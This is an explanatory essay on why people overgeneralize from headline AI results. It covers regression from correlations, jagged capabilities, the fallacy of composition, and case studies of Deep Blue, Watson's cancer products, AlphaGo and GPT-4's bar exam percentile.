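# How people overgeneralize from headline AI achievements

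## Inferring general ability from one result

People who learn that an AI system does one difficult thing well often conclude that it does other things well too. Suppose a program reliably detects pneumonia on chest scans. A hospital manager may conclude that it is good at diagnosis in general, although it may do badly on rarer diseases, unusual cases of common ones, or scans from a different population of patients. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, use this example to describe a habit that extends well beyond medicine. People make the same inference when a program wins a famous game or passes a professional exam, and they rely on it when they buy software, choose careers and forecast the future. Inferring nothing would also be a mistake, so people have to judge how much a given result supports.

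A *headline result* is a widely reported AI achievement on one defined task, such as a game win, an exam score or a proof. Many are scores on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A *capability belief* is a person's estimate of how well an AI system would do a task. *Overgeneralization* means raising one's estimate for other tasks more than the result supports. *Undergeneralization* means raising it too little, or lowering it too far after a failure.

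Overgeneralization and undergeneralization describe how much a belief changes in response to a result, not whether the belief ends up too high or too low. Suppose someone gives a system a 10% chance of drafting a sound contract, then reads about an exam score that justifies moving to 20%, and moves to 40%. That person has overgeneralized, but still underestimates the system if the true figure is 60%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls overestimating and underestimating an AI's capability "over-perception" and "under-perception", and argues that neither goes away entirely with repeated use, because workers find it hard to learn what an AI can truly do.

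Part of the difficulty is *jaggedness*, meaning that models are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising three chess endgames, each a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, including a board with draggable pieces, but most often they filled the board with impossible positions, such as one where it is White's turn and Black is already in check. A novice programmer might have struggled with the dragging but would have checked that the endgames worked. Newer models may well manage the task, as the researchers expected, but the paper's point is that nobody would have guessed where these models would fail. Someone who saw only the working board would have expected too much of the endgames. Seeing only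 the endgames might have led them to conclude, also wrongly, that the models could not program.

Mineault and colleagues think that progress concentrates where training data and measures of success are plentiful, and stalls where they are scarce. Users cannot see that pattern. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this as a problem in its own right, because a system that is very good on average can still be hard to use productively when its users do not know which kinds of tasks to avoid.

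### Why the inference works for people

Inferring a person's other abilities from one strong result is mostly reasonable. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the rest. Marks in classics and French had a correlation of 0.83 (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), and even mathematics and music reached 0.51. Psychologists have found the pattern repeatedly since, including between tests of very different mental abilities, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* counts it among the best-established findings in the field. *g versus c* points out exceptions, as close inspection of old test data turns up low, zero and occasionally negative correlations. Still, an employer who knows only that a stranger came top in mathematics has some reason to expect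 decent writing as well.

Psychologists disagree about why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Spearman proposed a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests, and thought it reflected one underlying ability. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes a rival account that doesn't require such an ability. On that account, any two mental tests draw on some of the same basic processes, and this overlap is enough to make the scores correlate.

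For judging AI the dispute matters less than what the two accounts share. Both explain the correlations by the way human minds work. Neither gives any reason to expect the same correlations in a machine that engineers built differently and trained on different material. (Neither rules them out. AI systems might have a general factor of their own, for reasons of their own.)

Judging AI by the pattern of human abilities misleads most obviously in the case of language. Until recently, anything that could hold a varied, sensible conversation was a person, and had a person's other abilities. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that chatbots have broken this link in practice, but that people still have the impression of a mind behind the words. Lack and colleagues suggest that this impression feeds overgeneralization, because someone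 who credits a program with "understanding" will expect that understanding to carry over to other tasks, as it does in people. This is plausible, but they ran no experiment to test it.

### How far one score should move an estimate

The correlation between two tasks, written r, determines how much a result on one should change a prediction about the other. To put both tasks on the same scale, we can measure each score by how many standard deviations it lies above the task's average. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread; on a bell curve, about 2% of people score two or more standard deviations above average.) If x is the first score and y is the second, we can predict y as some multiple b of x.

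On this scale, each set of scores has an average of 0 and an average square of 1, and the average of x times y is r. The average squared error of the prediction bx is the average of (y − bx)², which equals 1 − 2br + b². This is smallest when b = r, where it equals 1 − r². So if a person scores z on the first task, the best estimate of their score on the second is r times z, and actual scores scatter around that estimate with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

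The example is someone who scores 2 on the first task, better than about 98% of people. The last two columns are based on the assumption that the scores follow a bell curve.

| Correlation r | Predicted score on second task | Spread around the prediction | Chance of beating the average | Chance of scoring 2 or more again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 99.6% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 88% | 12% |
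| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 58% | 4% |

Even when the correlation between two tasks is 0.8, which is very strong, three out of four top performers on the first task do not do as well on the second. When the correlation is 0.1, the first result has almost no predictive value, raising the chance of beating the average on the second task only from 50% to 58%.

Overgeneralizing, in these terms, means using too high an r, or an r from the wrong population.

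People assume too high a correlation between one result and another even when they are judging other people rather than machines. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, asked volunteers to predict students' grades from their scores on a test of sense of humour, and told them that the test could not predict grades with high accuracy. The volunteers made predictions as if the correlation were about 0.70. Another group worked from a test of "mental concentration" and were told that its results varied with how the student had slept. Their predictions were just as extreme as those of people who were simply converting grades from one scale to another, as if the correlation were 1.

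These volunteers had little information and no feedback. Experienced officers on an Israeli army selection board made the same mistake, even though they knew that their forecasts of candidates' final grades in officer training had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.40 with the actual grades. Forecasts that weak should have stayed close to the average, with only 0.20 to 0.40 times the spread of the actual grades. Instead, the officers predicted top grades as often as the school gave them. So some of what looks like a mistake about AI is probably an ordinary mistake in judging evidence, which people would also make about a job applicant.

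Even careful people can make a separate error, which is to take r from the wrong population. Chess, which many people treat as a sign of general intelligence, is a good example. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled the available studies and found that chess skill had a correlation of 0.32 with fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) in young players, but only 0.11 in adults. A child two standard deviations above the average young player at chess should therefore be about 0.64 standard deviations above that average in reasoning. For an adult, the figure is 0.22. Because r is two thirds lower in adults than in children playing the same game, it would be surprising if either figure held for a computer.

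In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, the roboticist writes that when people hear that an AI system has performed some task, they credit it with the general competence they would expect of a person who could do the same. A related error is human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI. Brooks adds that people's estimate of the system's competence is "usually" far too high, but he offers little evidence for this. He also insists that large language models cannot reason at all, a claim that their later work in mathematics has made outdated, which suggests that people who know about overgeneralization can still underestimate AI.

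Correlations across AI systems can help predict how a model compares with other models, but not how it compares with people. Researchers have measured these correlations between benchmarks and even tried to reduce jaggedness to a single index. Suppose a model scores two standard deviations above the average model in mathematics, and that across models mathematics has a correlation of 0.8 with reading a cluttered diagram. The model should then be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average model at reading diagrams. That prediction can be exactly right even if every model reads diagrams worse than a ten-year-old. Comparing an AI with people on the second task requires some measurement of both on that task.

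### Another task, a whole job, AI in general

Suppose a model passes an accountancy exam. One reader concludes that it can prepare a tax return, another that it can replace an accountant, and a third that AI systems in general, including the free chatbot on their phone, can now do accounting. People often treat these conclusions as the same, but they require different evidence.

The arithmetic above applies to the step from the exam to the tax return, since that step goes from one task to another. The danger here lies mostly in tasks that sound alike or seem to require the same cleverness. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), which deals with emergencies, describes the risk that people will think a program is superhuman because it can recall facts on more topics than an encyclopedia covers, and will then trust it to translate for speakers of languages it handles badly.

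Even among people, exam results predict other test results much better than they predict performance in a job such as accounting. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) reviewed studies from this century covering 153 samples and 40,740 people. It estimated the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance at 0.22, after correcting for imprecise job ratings and for the narrow range of people in some samples. A widely used estimate from 1998 was 0.51. On the newer figure, someone two standard deviations above average in ability should be only 0.44 standard deviations above average in job performance.

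Part of the trouble is that jobs include long tasks, in which mistakes accumulate. If a task has n steps and a system gets each one right with probability p, it gets them all right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, that gives 61% for 50 steps. Mineault and colleagues compared this formula, which Toby Ord had applied to AI coding tasks, with the record of leading models. Under the formula, a task has to become about three times as long for the success rate to drop from 80% to 50%. For leading models since GPT-4 the factor is about five, so the formula somewhat underestimates how well they do as tasks get longer. For people it is about 25, perhaps because they notice that something has gone wrong and change course. A model's success rate on short tasks therefore justifies less confidence about long ones than the same rate would for a person. Anthropic's model Mythos completes half of the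 tasks that take a person 16 hours. At a factor of five, it would reach 80% only on tasks of about three hours.

One success proves that some AI system can do a task, but not that other systems can. People seem slow to distinguish between systems. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment whose participants viewed AI agents as a single, unified intelligence even after seeing evidence to the contrary. People can also overgeneralize from a failure, which does not prove that no AI system can do the task. For example, a person who has tried one weak chatbot may write off much stronger systems.

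### The fallacy of composition

Lack and colleagues call inferring broad competence from narrow competence a fallacy of composition, which means wrongly assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. In *The fallacies of composition and division*, the argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst worked out when the assumption is safe. A property passes from parts to whole if it is absolute, meaning it involves no comparison with a standard, and does not depend on how the parts fit together. For example, a heap of green peas is green. "Light" is relative, so a farm machine made entirely of light parts is still not light. "Poisonous" depends on structure, since sodium and chlorine are both poisonous but together make table salt. "World-class" is relative and also depends on how the parts fit together, so a team of eleven world-class footballers may be mediocre.

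"Competent", like "world-class", sets a different standard depending on what it describes. A competent exam answer meets a different standard from a competent accountant, who also has to make separate tasks fit together. So even passing a separate test for every task in a job would not show that a system could do the job. Headline results usually cover only one part of a job, so inferring general ability from them is also hasty generalization, which means drawing a conclusion about a whole population from a small or unrepresentative sample.

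An inference from one task to many can be reasonable. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst allow an argument to leave a premise unstated if someone could state it and the argument would then hold. For people, the missing premise is roughly "those who do well at this usually do well at that", and a century of test data supports it, within the limits set by the correlation r. The inference is just as reasonable for an AI system if the conclusion is stated as a probability and is supported by either a correlation from comparable systems or direct evidence that the new task needs only abilities that the old one tested. The hospital manager could support the inference by testing the program on the rarer diseases, using scans from the hospital's own patients.

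## Game wins: Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo

Games gave AI its first headline results, and early researchers chose them partly because they expected skill at a game to lead to other skills. Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories engineer who founded information theory, planned a chess program in detail before any computer could run it well. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he conceded that the program might have no practical importance, but he hoped it would act as a "wedge" for greater problems, including translating languages, routing telephone calls and making decisions in simplified military operations.

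Chess suited Shannon because its rules and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and its separate squares and turns fit a digital machine. He added that people generally think good chess requires "thinking", so a strong program would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by the word. But sharp rules and a discrete board also make chess unlike most of the other problems on his list, such as translation, where nobody can write down the rules or define a winning result.

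### Simon's forecasts and the first-step fallacy

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, went much further in a 1957 talk to operations researchers. He told them that machines could already think, learn and create, and "in a visible future" would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. In the passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020), his evidence was a program that designed small electric motors, another that played checkers fairly well, several that could play chess at a basic level, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music. In *The Shape of Automation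 for Men and Management* (1965), he forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus checked the 1957 forecasts two years before they were due. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reported that the chess program Simon had written with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw played poor but legal chess, and that a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in 1960. The program's reputation was much better than its play. Newell, Shaw and Simon had called it good in the opening while they were still debugging it, and a year later the mathematician Norbert Wiener was telling philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the textbook replies into the middle game.

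A geometry program received similarly exaggerated praise. W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in the field, praised it for a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the theorem was that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and that the proof goes back to Pappus, around the year 300.

Researchers in machine translation quickly built automatic dictionaries, but five US government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years without getting high-quality translation. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem, explained that the goal had looked close because researchers had solved many problems early on. Those were the simplest ones, he said, and the few that remained were very hard. The number of problems solved is a poor measure of progress if the easy ones come first.

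Bar-Hillel called the underlying mistake the *first-step fallacy*. Someone who calls an early success a first step assumes that more steps of the same kind will reach the goal, which nobody knows yet. Dreyfus made the same point by saying that, by the standards of some AI researchers, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon.

Dreyfus then made the opposite mistake. He argued that a strong player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board through a vague awareness of the whole position, which no digital computer could reproduce. He put chess and Go among the activities that computers could manage only to a small extent. Two years later, a program at MIT beat him at chess. He was right to warn that an early success does not show how far away the goal is, but nine years of feeble chess programs did not show this either, and he treated them as strong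 evidence that the goal was out of reach.

Simon's chess forecast took forty years to come true instead of ten. Asked for a citation in 1998, he called his forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). That is generous, given that the deadline was part of the forecast, but Simon, unlike Dreyfus, was right about the direction of computer chess.

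### Deep Blue

The machine that settled the chess question was Deep Blue, an IBM computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. The outline of its method is already in Shannon's paper. A program needs a way to score a position, and Shannon suggested a formula which, leaving out the king, comes to

f = 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5ΔW + 0.1ΔM

Here Δ means White's number minus Black's. Q, R, B, N and P stand for queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, W is the number of pawn weaknesses, and M is the number of legal moves. If White has an extra rook, Black has an extra knight and an extra pawn, and White has ten more legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 − 1 + 1 = 2 in White's favour.

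The program then looks ahead, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. If White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies would leave scores of +1, −7 and −6, White should play the first. The same reasoning works at any depth, but the number of positions grows rapidly. With about 30 legal moves per turn, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and Shannon estimated the number of complete games at around 10¹²⁰. So the program has to stop at some depth and rely on its scoring formula.

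Deep Blue used 480 custom chess chips to examine about 200 million positions per second, and most commentators put its victory over Kasparov down to speed. Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata disagreed in their half of Seirawan, Simon and Munakata's *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997). After the machine had discarded lines that could not matter, it faced an average of perhaps four or five moves per turn. IBM had doubled the machine's speed since it lost to Kasparov in 1996, but with 4.5 options per turn, doubling the speed lets it search only about 0.46 of a turn deeper (log 2 / log 4.5). Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement came from chess knowledge: a large library of openings, better scoring, and weights that changed with the kind of position, so that a bishop might count for more with one arrangement of pawns than with another.

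None of Deep Blue's skill carried over to other tasks, because its chips, its openings and the value it gave a bishop were all specific to chess. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, said in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) that changing the rules "even a little bit" would have forced the team to start over. McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, proposed a test using a board 8 squares by 32. He expected people to play almost as well as usual, because they would divide the board into regions and think about each in turn. Programs like Deep Blue considered only the position as a whole, so they would be unable to search deeply.

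*Newsweek* had billed the match as "The Brain's Last Stand". Saletan (1997) collected twenty reactions for the magazine *Slate*, and described the idea that computers were conquering us as the crudest and most common. Many of the others dismissed the machine. Commentators called Deep Blue a fancy calculator, and the *Los Angeles Times* asked whether it could get a joke. Saletan himself thought chess was a poor test of intelligence because its rules and goal are so clear. But he argued that this should not comfort anyone, since telephone operators were more intelligent than computers and AT&T had still used computers to eliminate 85% of them. His example shows that a narrow system can affect many people without being good at anything else.

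*Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) quotes Kasparov as saying in 1989, eight years before he lost to Deep Blue, that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history and people, which was impossible. He assumed that a machine would need a great mind to play such chess, as he thought a person would. People who overgeneralize from a win use this assumption to credit the machine with broader abilities, whereas Kasparov used it to predict that a machine would never win. Deep Blue beat him without being able to write plays, and winning did not give it that ability.

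Experts on computers and chess were also too pessimistic about the game itself. After Kasparov won in 1996, the AI researcher Drew McDermott told students that computers would need many years to challenge the best players, but they needed only one. McDermott admitted the error in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), but still did not consider Deep Blue intelligent. McDermott argued that searching "blindly" did not prove the machine stupid, because the brain's individual operations would look just as blind. Deep Blue was unintelligent, in McDermott's view, because it was so narrow. It could win a game of chess but could not recognize a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

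IBM claims in its company history, *Deep Blue*, that the machine's architecture contributed to later work in financial modelling, data mining and drug research, but gives no figures for how much. Even if the claim is right, Deep Blue itself went to a museum, and engineers built new systems for these new calculations.

### Watson

IBM's next public contest looked much more like ordinary work than chess did. In February 2011, its Watson system beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Contestants race to press a buzzer and answer clues on almost any subject, many of them full of puns and indirect references. Because Watson could do this, it seemed to understand English, an impression Deep Blue had not given.

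Watson first analysed the clue to work out what sort of thing the answer was, such as a president or a river. It then searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, news articles and reference works, without using the internet, and drew up a long list of candidate answers. It looked for passages supporting each candidate, and more than a hundred programs rated this evidence on points such as whether the candidate was the right type of thing, whether the dates fitted and how closely a passage's wording matched the clue. A statistical model, which IBM had trained on thousands of old clues and their official answers, combined these ratings into a probability. Watson pressed the buzzer only if its best candidate's probability was high enough.

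In the closing round of the first game, Watson answered "Toronto" in the category U.S. cities. Every contestant has to answer in that round, so Watson could not pass.

IBM applied the technology to medicine, especially cancer. The idea had some basis, because medical knowledge is also contained in a mass of text that no doctor has time to read, and Watson had already proved able to find answers in text. But IBM went well beyond that and promised to transform cancer care. Reporters joined in with headlines like "The future of health care could be elementary with Watson", one of the examples in Science-Based Medicine's *IBM Watson versus cancer*.

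The first big customer was the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas. From 2012 it worked with IBM on the Oncology Expert Advisor, which was meant to analyse the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients to help doctors advise on care and match patients with clinical trials, according to IT Pro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). The centre had spent $62.1 million by the time it halted the project. University auditors found that MD Anderson had skirted procurement rules, The Cancer Letter reported in *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017).

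The auditors examined contracts and did not judge the software's advice, so the audit does not prove that Watson failed at medicine, though people often cite it as proof. Even a good program can fail if its purchase is badly run. Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* reports more telling facts. Despite all the spending, doctors never put the system into use, and nobody had updated it to work with the hospital's new patient-record system, so it could not use current patient data.

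Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for individual cancer patients, was a separate product that IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold to hospitals around the world. Three years after sales began, reporters from the medical news site STAT interviewed dozens of doctors, IBM executives and AI experts about it. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, published in Scientific American, reports that only a few dozen hospitals had adopted the product and that it was falling far short of the expectations IBM had created. According to the version KQED published, it was still struggling to learn about different forms of cancer, and doctors outside the United States complained that its advice favoured American patients and methods. A copy of the article at Cancer Health notes that IBM had produced no scientific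 papers on how the product affected doctors or patients. This is probably the most damaging finding for a product that advises on cancer treatment, because buyers had little evidence to judge it by except the quiz and the marketing.

In 2018, STAT obtained slides that IBM's deputy chief health officer for Watson had presented the previous summer. They included "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", Healthcare Dive reported. In one test case, a lung cancer patient was already bleeding severely, and the software suggested a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. The slides attributed much of the problem to how the software was trained. Engineers and doctors had used a few hypothetical cases instead of real patients' records, and a few specialists' recommendations instead of official guidelines, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe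 and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*.

IBM disputed this account, and Fortune (2018) reported that no patients had been harmed. According to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), IBM also said that the recommendations drew on real patients' data and that 230 hospitals used the product. Wide adoption would not show that the advice was good. In 2022 IBM sold most of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

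Jeopardy! tested Watson's ability to find a fact in a large collection of text and estimate how likely it was to be right, but oncology requires much more than that.

| | *Jeopardy!* | Choosing a cancer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | One, which the show's writers already know | Specialists may disagree, and the result may take years to appear |
| Information supplied | A short clue with everything a player needs | Records with gaps and shorthand, in systems that change |
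| Past examples to learn from | Thousands of clues with official answers | Far fewer, and even a patient's outcome does not show what another treatment would have done |
| When unsure | Leave the buzzer alone | The patient still needs a decision |
| Setting | The same rules every night | Drugs, guidelines and budgets differ between countries and change over time |

Watson's win on a television quiz show was weak evidence that it could help treat cancer, as it would be for a human champion without medical training. IBM sold many different products under the Watson name, so a hospital could easily believe it was buying the machine from television, but the cancer product depended on new training by a small group of doctors. That product's failure is equally weak evidence about AI in medicine as a whole, because later medical systems use different methods and data.

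### AlphaGo

Go is an East Asian board game with simpler rules than chess but far more possible moves. After one move by each side, chess has 400 possible sequences and Go has almost 130,000. McCarthy pointed out in 1997 that Deep Blue's approach would not work for Go. A player may have up to 361 possible moves, so a program cannot examine them all and has to select the promising ones, which chess programmers had largely given up trying to do.

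In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. AI experts had thought such a win was decades away, according to TechYes' *Deep Blue developer speaks on how to beat Go and crack chess*. People who had taken the weakness of Go programs as a sign that computers lacked some essential human intuition had to revise that view.

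Like Deep Blue, AlphaGo looked ahead and scored positions, but it had learned how to do both. DeepMind trained one neural network on about 30 million positions from human games until it could suggest the moves a strong player would consider. It then had the program play against itself and used those games to train a second network to estimate which side would win from any position. During a match, the first network narrowed the search and the second helped judge where each line led. Simon and Munakata had recommended this direction in 1997, arguing that programs should learn from published games and their own analysis because people could not program in enough patterns by hand.

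AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, could only play Go. It was as narrow as Deep Blue, and anyone who concluded from the match that it could plan a military campaign or run a company was overgeneralizing just as badly.

After AlphaGo, DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, without human games, and beat the original. DeepMind then removed the parts that were specific to Go. The resulting program, AlphaZero, also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), starting with only the rules. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

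DeepMind used the same training procedure for Go and chess but trained a separate network for each game, so no skill passed from Go to chess. The network that played chess could not have played a sensible move of Go. In 2022, DeepMind researchers reused the procedure for AlphaTensor, which treats the search for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers as a single-player game. The procedure also influenced AlphaProof, one of the systems behind the recent results in mathematics.

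### Systems and methods

People can generalize from a headline result to the system, concluding that the same program can do other tasks, or to the method, concluding that engineers could use the same approach to build a program for another task. AlphaGo itself could do almost no other tasks, but within two years engineers had used its approach to build a program that played chess.

Generalizing from the method behind a win is safer than generalizing from the win itself only if one knows what the method needs. AlphaZero's method needs exact rules, so that a computer can work out the consequences of any move, and a clear result at the end. It also needs an amount of practice that is possible only when mistakes do no harm. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself. Shogi meets these conditions, and so does formal proof, where a computer can check every step. Cancer treatment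 doesn't meet them, because nobody can simulate a patient accurately enough to try out millions of treatments, and doctors cannot give a real patient a bad drug to teach a program that it is bad. AlphaGo's victory was therefore a reason to expect more from AI in some fields unrelated to Go, but hardly any reason to do so in oncology.

Simon's forecasts were also mostly about methods, so his error cannot be explained just by saying that he confused a checkers program with a mind. He thought the techniques behind the early programs would need only moderate extension. In fact, computer chess needed decades of faster hardware and accumulated chess knowledge, and Go needed learning techniques that his generation did not have in usable form. Knowing what a method requires can show which tasks are within its range, but predicting when it will achieve them also requires estimating how long the missing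 parts will take to invent. A first success provides very little information about that.

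## GPT-4 and the bar exam

A licensing exam looks like much better evidence that an AI can do a job than a board game or a quiz show. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated US bar exam, the test people take to qualify as lawyers, with a score in the top 10%. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the score as 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, around the 10th percentile.

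The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use. It takes twelve hours over two days. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the rest come from six essays and two "performance tests". In each performance test, candidates receive a file of facts and a small library of legal materials and write something like a memo.

OpenAI left the testing to outside researchers, two of whom worked for the legal AI company Casetext. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes their method and results. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with about 68% for the average student. For the written parts, the researchers entered one sub-question at a time, and two of the researchers graded the essays themselves. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tests. The researchers calculated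 a total score of 297, one point below OpenAI's figure and well above the pass mark, which ranges from 260 to 273 depending on the state.

The legal press reported the percentile in headlines such as ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. Forbes wrote that GPT-4 "beats 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar". The press release from Katz's university, Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), made the strongest claim, that the result proved AI could do complex legal tasks as well as people or better. This generalizes from one exam to a large part of a profession. Above the Law's *New GPT-4 Passes All Sections Of The Uniform Bar Exam* (2023) instead suggested in its headline that the result might finally end the bar exam. But if the exam is a poor enough test to abolish, passing it is also poor evidence that a program can practise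 law.

OpenAI's own results gave readers reason to be careful. The table that includes GPT-4's bar exam result also places it between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a school English literature exam, at the 54th on a graduate admissions writing test, and below the 5th in competitive programming. Few people would expect a lawyer who scored in the top tenth on the bar exam to do so badly at literature essays. OpenAI also wrote that the model was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

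GPT-4's exam results are now out of date. In 2023, law professors at the University of Maryland gave GPT-4 grades between B and C− on their exams. Two years later, the same group gave OpenAI's o3 grades between A+ and B, and developers have since released much stronger models. Current models can pass law exams, but it is still unclear what passing implies about their legal work.

### The top 10% of which group?

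Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where the 90th percentile came from. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. A footnote in an early draft by Katz's team mentioned a chart "from a recent exam administration". GPT-4's score is at roughly the 90th percentile on a chart for the Illinois bar exam of February 2019, but most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. On the Illinois chart for July, GPT-4's score is at the 68th percentile.

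Even the July group includes many people retaking the exam, so Martínez also estimated how first-time candidates score. Their average is 287.6, and the spread, which he worked out from New York's pass rate, comes to a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is therefore 0.3 standard deviations above average, which is the 62nd percentile on a bell curve. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. Without them, GPT-4 beats (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45%, of those who passed. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, but its tables give 45%.)

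| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 15th percentile for written work is the roughest of these estimates. Martínez calculated it by leaving out everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, but a candidate with weak essays can still pass by doing well on the multiple-choice questions.

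The written score itself is also uncertain. Official graders train for the work, use a detailed marking guide and practise on the same 30 essays until their marks agree. Katz's team instead compared GPT-4's answers with sample "good" answers whose marks are unknown. They admitted they could not reproduce the official process, but said they had graded conservatively and that colleagues who read selected answers had marked them at least as high. If the true score was nine points lower, GPT-4 would still have passed comfortably, but it would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the written half. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion.

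Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, but found that the score depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the questions right when he simply told it to answer, and 79.5% when he gave it detailed instructions and worked examples. Compared with people who had passed the exam, those scores were at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. Most members of the public who type in a legal question use a prompt much closer to the simple one.

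Correcting the percentile fixes only one of the two mistakes. Someone who knew that GPT-4 scored at the 62nd percentile could still overgeneralize by concluding that it was slightly better at legal work than the average new lawyer.

### What a pass predicts

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces the idea to psychology, where researchers can observe answers to a questionnaire but not the personality trait behind them. He finds that AI researchers mostly skip this problem and treat a good score on a mathematics benchmark as mathematical ability. Users care about the ability, because they want to know whether the model can do their taxes.

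The same score can support a conclusion about one candidate but not about another. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* gives the example of a candidate who sees the exam paper the night before. Examiners disqualify such a candidate even if every answer is correct, because the score no longer shows what they know.

A law firm that hires someone who has passed the bar exam relies on many abilities that the exam did not test. The new lawyer can probably notice that a client has left out an important fact, look up a case, and remember what a partner said a few days earlier. Most candidates have spent seven years in higher education, and those who pass usually have these other abilities too. It is reasonable to infer one human ability from another on the unstated premise that they usually occur together, but nobody had established that premise for GPT-4.

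The exam is an imperfect measure of legal skill even for people. Martínez points out that it covers general principles, not the law of any particular state, and that lawyers do not answer multiple-choice questions in their work. The essays are closer to what lawyers do, and GPT-4 did worse on them than on the multiple-choice questions.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that the bar exam's faults especially favour language models, because it gives too much weight to subject knowledge, which such models are best at, and too little to practical skills. They wanted researchers to study professionals using AI in their jobs, which is harder to do. Reiter (2025), in *benchmarks distract us from what matters*, cites a review of AI in law by Kapoor and colleagues, which found that the abilities with the most impact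 on legal work are the hardest to measure.

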